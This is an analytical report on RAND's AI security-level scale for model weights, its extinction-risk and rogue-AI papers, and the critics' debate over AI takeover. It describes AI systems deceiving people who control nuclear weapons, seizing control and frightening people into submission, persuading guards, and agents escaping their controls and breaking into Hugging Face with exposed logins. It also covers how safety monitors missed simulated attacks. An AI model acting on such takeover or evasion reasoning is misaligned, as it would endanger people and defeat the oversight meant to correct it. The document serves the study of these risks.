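Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The other fourteen were government security specialists, security industry experts and insider-threat specialists. Those thanked by name include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, and Anne Neuberger, then a White House security adviser. Nevo and colleagues also thank Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among those who helped with editing, review and strategy.

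More than half of the interviewees had worked for the kind of company that the scale measures, so a critic could argue that the industry had undue influence on the report. But company staff would have had a motive to make the scale easy, and the result was unflattering to their employers.

The team used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 routes to the weights, from software flaws to dishonest employees. They kept a route if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The team placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. For example, if a route scored 1 for the two weakest classes and 3 for the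 next, the defence against it would belong to level 3. The team then adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation, so the final lists depend a good deal on judgment.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a technical paper, gives a definition of each level, which comes to roughly this:

- **Level 1** probably stops amateurs.
- **Level 2** probably stops most professional opportunists, who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
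- **Level 3** probably stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4** probably stops most standard operations by the leading hacking institutions, which in practice means states.
- **Level 5** could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the strongest such institutions.

Each level has a goal, which is to stop a certain kind of attacker, and a benchmark, which is a list of measures RAND thinks would achieve that goal. Companies have treated the goals and the benchmarks very differently.

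Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the published scores are what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what states can do, which is unsurprising because states hide their methods. So levels 4 and 5, which matter most to national security, rest on the least settled opinions. Insiders were a rare point of agreement across the whole scale, and the experts generally considered them a serious risk.

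The report's summary ends with eight urgent measures, most of which the team thought a company could carry out in about a year. They include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outsiders to attempt realistic break-ins. Nevo and colleagues write that Level 5, protection against the strongest attackers, is "currently not feasible" for a model connected to the internet, and that the necessary technology might take five years.

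### What Google and Anthropic have promised

The report was in use before it was published. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), a paper from the same month, describes the five levels from an advance version and suggests that AI labs build them into their safety policies. It includes sample wording for a company's pledge to reach level 4 before training any model that could be dangerous enough to need the third tier of Anthropic's safeguards. In August the careers group 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, published *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the report's lead author. People already worried about AI risk needed little persuading, though, so companies' safety policies are a harder test of the report's influence.

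Google DeepMind's safety framework assigns security levels to models according to what they can do. It defines security level N as protection "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL N", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A model that gives substantial help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons gets level 2. The evaluators welcomed Google's explanation of its reasons but called "generally aligned" a vague qualifier.

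In a footnote to its framework, Google writes that it is adopting RAND's goals and principles "rather than the benchmarks". The benchmarks list specific measures, so an outsider can check whether a company has taken them. It is far harder to check whether a company has met a goal such as being able to defeat a crime syndicate, which is the part of the scale Google adopted.

The choice of level 2 is also debatable. By RAND's definition, level 2 is not designed to keep out organised criminals, who might well want to sell a model that helps with weapons. Google acknowledges that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging". Elsewhere in the framework, it weighs stronger security against "the resulting costs to innovation" and decides that they are probably too high. For some capabilities it names no security level. Google isn't misusing the scale, because Nevo and colleagues left such choices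 to the developer, but a reader who sees RAND's name in the policy may assume that RAND endorsed the level Google chose.

Anthropic refers to a higher security level but promises less. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND appears only in the industry column. There, Anthropic writes that adequate protection "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of AI: systems that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could fully automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. It adds that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

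Anthropic, for its own part, promises to keep protections at least as strong as its "ASL-3" standard in the weapons case, and to fund ambitious security research in the other. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own package of safeguards, and its security half covers less than RAND's level 3, with which it is easily confused. In May 2025 the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to the systems that handle weights (Anthropic 2026, log of changes). Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of it on the one danger about which RAND's experts largely agreed.

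Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, introduced the two columns. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops to add protections while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It also cited RAND's judgment that security against the strongest states is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is a fair reading of the report, but RAND's sentence about feasibility concerns attackers at level 5, while Anthropic's own recommendation is level 4. Anthropic therefore used RAND's authority to excuse a weaker promise, which people who praise RAND for lending credibility seldom mention.

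Between February and July, Anthropic kept its reference to RAND's level 4 but changed which models would require it. In February, a model qualified if it gave significant help to a moderately resourced team with expert backing and the resulting damage could far exceed that of COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists, which was a stricter condition, but the threshold for damage had dropped to a level comparable to COVID-19.

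OpenAI does not appear to have tied its own commitments to a RAND level. Outsiders have done it for them.

### Grading the companies

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered far too low to keep out a state like China. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the article and notes that Reuters could not verify it.

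Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This objection has some merit because much of what separates level 2 from level 3, such as how many employees can reach the weights, is hard to see from outside. But in an August risk report, Anthropic had said that neither its own security nor any other leading developer's was good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It also treated state attackers using new techniques as "out of scope". That admission shows that Anthropic does not reach level 4. Whether it reaches level 3 is less certain, since the doubt rests on the two anonymous people, Rosen, and the exclusion of insiders from ASL-3.

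Neuberger, who has since left government, told the newspaper that the labs "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to", according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. She is well placed to know, but she was one of the experts RAND consulted in 2024, so she is not an independent judge of the value of its scale. Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive material. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. In 2024, RAND listed reducing the number of people with access among its urgent measures, which it considered mostly achievable within about a year.

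The companies are at least spending on the problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covers reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. A company that feared only ordinary criminals would have little reason to hire people who know how states steal secrets.

No developer seems to have published proof, or an outside audit, that it meets any RAND level. This is partly because RAND defined the levels by the attackers a company could withstand, which is hard to verify. If a company has never detected a theft, its defences may be excellent, no state may have tried yet, or a state may have succeeded unnoticed, and the company cannot tell which. An auditor would have to work from lists of security measures instead. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to write such a list for the top level, drawing on RAND's report and existing American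 rules, including those for buildings where officials handle secret intelligence. If auditors adopt a list like this, the complaint that the levels are vague will be much weaker, and the cost of compliance will be much easier to see.

### Is it the weights that matter?

Some of Anthropic's rivals told VentureBeat in January 2024, when only RAND's interim report was out, that they doubted the premise. Nick Frosst said that Cohere protects its weights because losing them would hurt its business. Yoav Shoham said that AI21 Labs also keeps its weights as trade secrets, but he doubted that weights are "the key enabler of bad actors". His company relied more on strict terms of use and on models built for narrow tasks, which are harder to abuse.

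So the doubters also protect their weights, but they dispute why it matters, and the answer affects how much security is worth buying. A company that fears competitors and criminals can sensibly stop at level 3 or below. Level 4 is worth its price only if theft by a state would hurt people other than the company's shareholders, and a company has little commercial motive to pay to protect those people. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that governments should require more security.

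Ian Bremmer of Eurasia Group, who is otherwise critical of effective altruism, thought it wrong to assume that the push to secure weights came "purely" from "cynical business calculations". He also called the dispute over open and closed models legitimate. Dan deBeaubien of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, was more concerned about how employees use chatbots at work than about securing weights.

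Frosst was arguing against an existential threat, but there is reason to protect weights from theft even if AI never threatens humanity's survival. Nevo had told VentureBeat in late 2023 that AI models might plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years, and he was roughly right. By December 2026, according to Mehta, American officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects banks and government secrets.

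Shoham's doubt has held up better. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and were using them for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. A company could have met level 5 and still had this incident, because Nevo and colleagues explicitly excluded misuse of ordinary access from their study.

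But the way the incident ended also supports RAND's argument. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about them. It could not have done that if they had copied the weights, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring for as long as they like.

Rivals can also imitate a model without taking its file by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models. RAND's catalogue had included distillation, but in 2024 the experts agreed only that they were very unsure how feasible it was. The agencies' warning suggests that the experts should have ranked it high. Securing the file does not prevent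 distillation, because the copying goes through the same service that paying customers use.

The 2024 report left out the ideas behind a model, partly because an engineer can carry them out of the building in their head. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the five levels to those ideas and counted 44 ways of losing them, including careless talk at conferences. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who learned three years' worth of improvements would need roughly a twentieth as much computing to reach the same result. The first two levels of protection cost little. The top two would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, some of which might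 be impossible without the state's help. Researchers who value open discussion have more to lose from the extended scale than from the original.

### Models that anyone can download

In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, were only months behind the leading models. Many of the best are Chinese, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports researchers' view that they are narrowing the gap between China and the United States. The RAND report does not help with such models because, as Nevo and colleagues note, there is no point in guarding particular copies once a developer has published the weights.

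The open models change the benefit of protecting weights. A criminal group that fails to steal a leading model can download a similar one for free some months later, so level 3 gives the public little more than those months to prepare. That time can be valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software, but it helps less against biological weapons, because defences against them take longer to build. Protection has a different value against a state, because a few months' lead might be just what it wants. If the American agencies are right about distillation, some of the progress in open models may come from copying closed ones.

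All this is consistent with RAND's own advice. Nevo and colleagues write that the right level depends partly on whether "comparable capabilities are already available through other means", and in 2026 most everyday abilities are, or soon will be. The case for level 4 is now strongest for the few abilities that only the leading models have, such as the code-breaking that alarmed officials in December, and for models that companies have not yet released.

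The scale also matters to advocates of open weights. If a government required level 3 for some class of model, it would in effect ban anyone from publishing the weights of those models, because a file that anyone can download meets no security level. RAND has not proposed this. Its researchers wrote only that a decision to publish should consider whether the risks justify controlling access. But a rule meant to prevent theft could ban open weights without a legislature ever debating whether to do so.

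RAND's scale rates how well model weights are protected, but it doesn't specify how much protection each model needs. Nevo and colleagues declined to settle that question in 2024, as did Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in 2026. Companies have made their own choices. Google chose level 2 for models that could help with weapons, and Anthropic recommended level 4 to the industry. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy proposal from November 2026, would take the choice away from companies. It would give NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies six months to sort AI models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, as the government already does for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens.

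## The report on extinction risk: criticism from opposite sides

In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether an AI could kill every human being. They concluded that this would be very hard but that they could not rule it out. People who consider extinction likely thought this conclusion complacent, while sceptics doubt that a serious institution should study the question at all.

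### Three ways to kill everyone

Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and described it for the public in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too numerous, too adaptable and too widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would refute it. The researchers assumed that an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They counted only literal extinction, so a disaster that killed billions but left a few viable communities did not qualify.

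They chose three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

Vermeer wrote that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, because there are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

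Pathogens came closer to being an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to spare just one person in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come near that, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk.

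The report's most alarming finding was about the climate. Ordinary warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers added that they did not see clearly what AI would contribute.

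In all three cases, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic monitoring and investing in AI safety research. These measures would be worth taking even if AI never posed an extinction risk.

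Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". This is the weakest step in his essay, because nobody can decide that the benefits outweigh the danger without at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is. Vermeer doubted the value of forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, and he gives no figure of his own. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is 80 million of the people now alive, which many would think too much to risk for faster progress. If it is one in ten million, the expected loss is 800 people, and hardly anyone would hesitate to go ahead.

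He also treats a halt as all or nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would stop dangerous advances "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Under such an agreement, people would give up future benefits but keep the ones they have.

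### How the finding became reassurance

The magazine printed Vermeer's essay under the line "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy". About a month later, ConsumerAffairs ran *RAND Scientist* under the headline "AI probably won't kill us all". The article says Vermeer considers extinction "highly unlikely" and presents as quotations several sentences that are not in his essay. One of its summary points is that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely routes to extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat. On climate, this is nearly the opposite of the report, which called the mass production of potent greenhouse gases a true extinction threat and expressed uncertainty about pathogens.

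The reassurance also has a logical flaw. The team's hypothesis covers every scenario anyone could describe, so finding that nuclear war would not kill everyone leaves the other scenarios open. No number of such findings could prove the hypothesis, but a single scenario that would kill everyone would refute it. By the researchers' own method, the result about gases should therefore have been the main finding, with the caveat that people could cause extinction this way without AI.

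Vermeer is partly responsible for how readers took the report. He told them that pandemics and nuclear war were real concerns, "more so than AI doom", and that his team had swallowed its "AI skepticism" to do the work. Near the end he wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, but fewer people read that far. RAND's biological study was received in a similar way. Its first key finding was firmer than its data allowed.

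### The reply from people who expect the worst

Critics who work on existential risk responded to RAND in June 2025. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, their commentary on a later RAND paper, mentions their earlier disagreement with RAND's researchers about extinction.

In their original reply, the critics first objected that Vermeer and his colleagues gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three dangers that people already worry about. They argued that the researchers were, in effect, trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. Vermeer's essay mentions people who expect an AI to use new technology such as nanotechnology, but his team did not analyse that route.

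One reader of the reply objected that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and that the critics should first name a strategy RAND had missed. This is a reasonable request, because an unknown weapon is impossible to assess and a critic can invoke one against any reassuring study. But RAND had claimed to test a statement about all scenarios, so the burden was on its researchers to explain why three were enough.

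The critics' main objection was that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. Conquerors rarely kill all the inhabitants of a territory. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless and then rule. The critics cited the Netherlands, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. By their count, the bombing killed 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. The later commentary describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1 percent of humanity, or 80 million people, and frightens the rest into submission.

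The critics also argued that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed. It might order one part of the population to kill another, or have people build weapons without telling them the purpose. Dictators have organised genocides with simple technology. In the discussion that followed, the critics added that such an AI would have no reason to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

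The critics also thought the report was more worrying than Vermeer's essay. The report found a serious risk that AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons, either by deceiving the people who can order a launch or by gaining unauthorised control. It dismissed these as extinction threats only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, which the critics found hardly comforting. They also objected to the assumption that an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, since it could hire or trick people into doing the work.

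The critics agreed with RAND's decision to study what an AI could do and leave aside whether it would want to, because a sufficiently capable system is dangerous through either its own aims or its owner's. They asked RAND to redo the analysis and publish the result.

### An AI with unlimited time

This objection adds the premise that an AI could take control of humanity and keep it, which RAND did not examine. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon do not seem to argue anywhere that this is impossible. They asked only whether an AI could exterminate people who were still free to resist, hide and isolate themselves.

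Critics go too far if they say that the researchers considered only a single attack. The Sociable quotes a passage in which they write that a capable adversary might combine several methods, for example by following a pathogen with nuclear strikes on any surviving population centres. In another passage, they warn that the remnant of a collapsed society could face a high risk of extinction because it would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. They also required that an AI be able to run without human maintainers, because they expected it to need follow-up attacks after society broke down. They therefore allowed for a campaign in stages, though they did not consider an AI that ruled the survivors.

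An AI in power would find the four requirements much easier to meet:

| What an AI would need | During an attack on free people | After a lasting takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | Yes | Yes, unless people die out because it does not care about them |
| Control of key physical systems | It would have to seize them against resistance | It would already have them |
| The ability to run without human maintainers | From the moment society collapses | Only at the end, since it could force people to maintain it until machines could |
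| The ability to persuade people and hide | Throughout | Mostly to gain control, since threats might be enough afterwards |

The difference is clearest with the gases. An attacker who wanted to release a few hundred million tonnes would have to build the factories in secret, while a ruler could build them openly and make a million tonnes a year for a few centuries.

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of what extinction would require, supports the critics on this point. According to the review, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be insufficient. RAND's team tested mainly whether a weapon could reach everyone. An AI that controlled governments, factories and communications would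 have removed most of people's ability to respond before it used any weapon.

The example of Rotterdam is less convincing. When the bombs fell, the German army was already fighting inside the Netherlands and could occupy the country. German bombing later killed more than 40,000 British civilians, a share of the population roughly seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam, and Britain did not surrender. Terror seems to work when the victims also face an army they cannot stop and expect to live if they give in. An AI would need something equivalent to the army, and if it meant to kill everyone in the end, it would have to hide that.

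The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because armies came from outside. No outside army could end a worldwide AI takeover, which makes it more plausible that the takeover would be permanent. But the AI could still lose control, because it would depend on power stations and chip factories, other AIs might compete with it, and its successors might have different aims.

A small calculation shows how much depends on permanence. Suppose that in each year under the AI's control, people have a chance r of regaining power and a chance e of dying out, and that neither changes over time. The chance that extinction comes first is then about

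e ÷ (e + r)

If e is 0.1 percent and r is 1 percent, extinction comes first about 9 times in 100. If r is only 0.01 percent, it comes first about 91 times in 100. If r is zero, extinction is certain eventually, however small e is. Critics who appeal to unlimited time are assuming that r is zero or very close to it. They also have to show that the AI makes e larger, by wanting people gone or by not caring whether they survive, because over billions of years even a tiny yearly risk would wipe out a humanity that had never built an AI.

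The possibility that an AI would not care about people also undermines RAND's first requirement, that the AI aim to cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe does not require hostility or intent to harm. They treat permanent loss of power and of the ability to recover as outcomes to study alongside extinction. If an AI covered farmland with solar panels, the people who relied on that land would lose their food whatever the AI had intended.

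Loss of control does not have to begin with an attack, either. *Position*, a 2025 conference paper, describes "gradual disempowerment", in which AI slowly replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government. Voting and consumer choice then have less influence, and institutions that no longer need people's participation have less reason to serve them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also considers gradual loss of control more likely than sudden loss. RAND's method would not detect this, because no one in these accounts is trying to kill people. However, the accounts describe a loss of power, and a further argument is needed to show that this would lead to extinction.

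The omission is easier to defend in the report than in Vermeer's *Scientific American* essay. The same reader who asked for an overlooked strategy defended the report, saying that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to techniques capable of causing extinction and was not trying to comfort anyone. That defence is fair, since a study of three techniques may leave other questions alone. It is weaker for the essay, in which Vermeer told a general audience that it would be very hard for AI "to get rid of us all" and did not mention that his team had skipped the scenario his opponents fear most.

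### What the authors have answered

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon do not appear to have replied to these critics. The nearest thing to a reply is a remark Vermeer made in January 2026. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he considers an extinction-level AI catastrophe a low-probability event but thinks loss of control is likely enough that people should prepare for it. The critics had linked these two risks, and his remark does not answer them because he did not explain why an AI that escaped control for good would be unlikely to cause extinction.

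RAND has taken up the missing premise elsewhere. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, advise governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and design systems that are secure from the start. The later paper that the critics reviewed, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, hypothesizes that people can protect critical infrastructure even from an AI far more intelligent than they are. If so, a takeover would be very difficult and the argument from unlimited time would lose its starting point.

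The critics hoped the safeguards would work, since they would protect against any AI, whoever built or stole it. But several had already failed against human attackers, they noted. Disconnecting a system from the internet did not stop Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The critics preferred a proposal to make an AI persuade several people before it could get through a control. If each of five guards has a 10 percent chance of giving in, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If one argument works on all of them equally, the chance is still 10 percent. The protection therefore depends heavily on how different the guards are from one another, and the critics were not sure that the risk could become as small as RAND's researchers hoped.

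### Objections to asking at all

Sceptics about existential risk object that attention from respectable institutions gives a speculative idea credibility it has not earned. RAND could not answer this objection by improving its method. None of the sceptics in this part of the dispute names the RAND report, so their arguments apply to it only by extension.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. (Vermeer's essay dates it to 2024.) The statement appeared on a website without supporting analysis, but it helped the idea of AI extinction risk gain standing. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*,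 mention the speech in a review of the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), an essay from a Washington think tank published two months after RAND's report, makes the clearest case for other priorities. It argues that officials and researchers should devote most of their time to more urgent harms, and approves of governments' shift away from existential risk at their AI summit in Paris that year. It says that AI systems do what people tell them, but that people can specify a task badly, which could be disastrous with a superintelligent system. It argues that there is still plenty of time, because AI companies are "not very close" to building anything that could threaten humanity.

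The argument about timing has aged badly. Brookings argued in July 2025 that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near the level of an ordinary research technician. A little over a year later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities". By then, agents had also broken into outside companies' systems. The argument about priorities does not depend on the forecast, but it is much weaker if the problem is no longer distant.

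*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) makes the point without assuming slow progress. Franzen writes that he worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reassesses two 2025 publications that treat the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade as almost certain. Vermeer's essay is far from that position, and a sceptic could agree with most of it.

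The criticism that such research lends credibility to predictions of doom applies only partly to RAND's report. News coverage cited RAND to reassure people. It is also hard to call Vermeer's remedies a diversion from present problems, since fewer warheads and better disease surveillance would help even if AI never became dangerous. Sceptics can still answer that officials will see even a reassuring study as a sign that the question deserves a research team. But officials were already hearing the warning, and RAND's list of four things an AI would need to cause extinction gives them a way to question it, which a one-sentence statement does not.

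Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by p(doom), insiders' shorthand for the chance of disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Estimates run as high as the 99.99 percent given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the figure at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is making a wild guess. Vermeer's narrow definition avoided this confusion, but it also meant that he and his critics were often assessing different events.

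The term "loss of control" appears in California's AI law, a bill in the US Senate and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that the people who must act on these texts lack a shared understanding of what it means.

### The paper on stopping a rogue AI

In November 2025, six months after Vermeer's extinction report, RAND published his *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which starts roughly where his critics had wanted the earlier report to start. Vermeer (2025) assumes that an AI has escaped control, is spreading around the world and threatens the survival of the US government or of people generally. He asks whether the United States could stop it quickly and on its own.

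He considered three drastic measures that people in this field often mention for stopping a rogue AI: sending another AI after it, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics on the ground. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that each could do great damage. Using another AI looked more promising than the other two but was highly speculative. He argued that governments would do better to plan together before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so the paper does not show that people could never stop a rogue AI.

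The paper quietly departs from the extinction report in two ways. In May, Vermeer's dangerous AI had to aim to cause extinction. In November, he cited that report but described an AI whose goals "lead it to threaten human beings on a large scale", which is much closer to his critics' view. In May he had also rejected shutting down AI. In November he listed the "shut-it-down approach" among possible ways to prevent a catastrophe, alongside safety research and other methods, and declined to rank them. He may only have been summarising the literature. But if there is no cure, as he concluded, the argument for expensive prevention gets stronger, and he did not repeat his earlier objection to a halt.

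Open Philanthropy and similar donors helped fund the work, and its emphasis on prevention would please them. But it would be hard to attribute the conclusion to their influence, because each option fails for practical reasons that a reader can check. Two reviewers examined the paper, one from Wichita State University and one from RAND.

It was received more warmly than the extinction report. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, told Vox that he was "heartened" to see parts of the national security establishment engage with such questions. He broadly agreed with the conclusions and was even more sceptical than Vermeer about using AI to control AI. Vermeer had this time taken loss of control as given, and Soares's approval suggests that the earlier dispute was more about the question chosen for the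 extinction report than about RAND.

The press also misread this paper, but in the opposite direction. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a Ukrainian summary of the Vox article, presents the three options as proposed responses. Vermeer examined them because others kept suggesting them, and he argued that nobody should count on them.

### After the break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their controls and broke into outside companies' systems. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. They used exposed logins to enter at least four other services on the way. In September, several Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity,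 and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

There is little sign that these events led people back to RAND's two papers. Axios' guide to how AI could kill everyone cites RAND only for its proposals against AI-aided biological weapons. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) covers almost the same ground as Vermeer's November paper without mentioning it. It reaches a similar conclusion, that a powerful AI runs on many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull".

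The Hugging Face break-in fits Vermeer's definition of a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control in ways that neither developers nor users intended. It shows that a system can get past its controls without aiming to harm people, which favours the critics' account over the May report's list of requirements. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, or about an AI that keeps control permanently. The agents did not hold on to anything, and the International AI Safety Report for 2026 judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

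Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person, which makes for good headlines but obscures what went wrong. That complaint applies to Vermeer's title but hardly to his definition, which doesn't require the machine to have will or malice. Still, readers who see "rogue AI" in a RAND publication will probably picture a villain, and the November paper's phrase "hunter/killer AI" reinforces that impression.

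Companies have since worked on the local measures that Vermeer left out. OpenAI told Axios that an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and that staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring caught only eight attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten.

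## The "five hard problems" paper and the quarrel over its premise

Jim Mitre, then head of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, described something like the Hugging Face break-in to Congress more than a year before it happened. On 25 March 2025 he asked the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee to picture an AI with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and act on its own across the internet. His written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), condensed a paper of the same name that he and Joel Predd had published in February.

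Mitre opened by asking what the US government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of people. If the world has 30 million programmers, the top 1 percent is 300,000 people, so the model would do the work of more than three times that number. Mitre did not predict such an announcement. He defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks and acknowledged that people hotly dispute when it might come. He argued that it was plausible enough, with large enough consequences, for security officials to plan for it.

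### The five problems

- **Wonder weapons.** A country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as an AI so good at breaking into networks that one cyberattack leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what makes a military strong, for instance by favouring forces that hide over forces that search. Mitre thinks that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.
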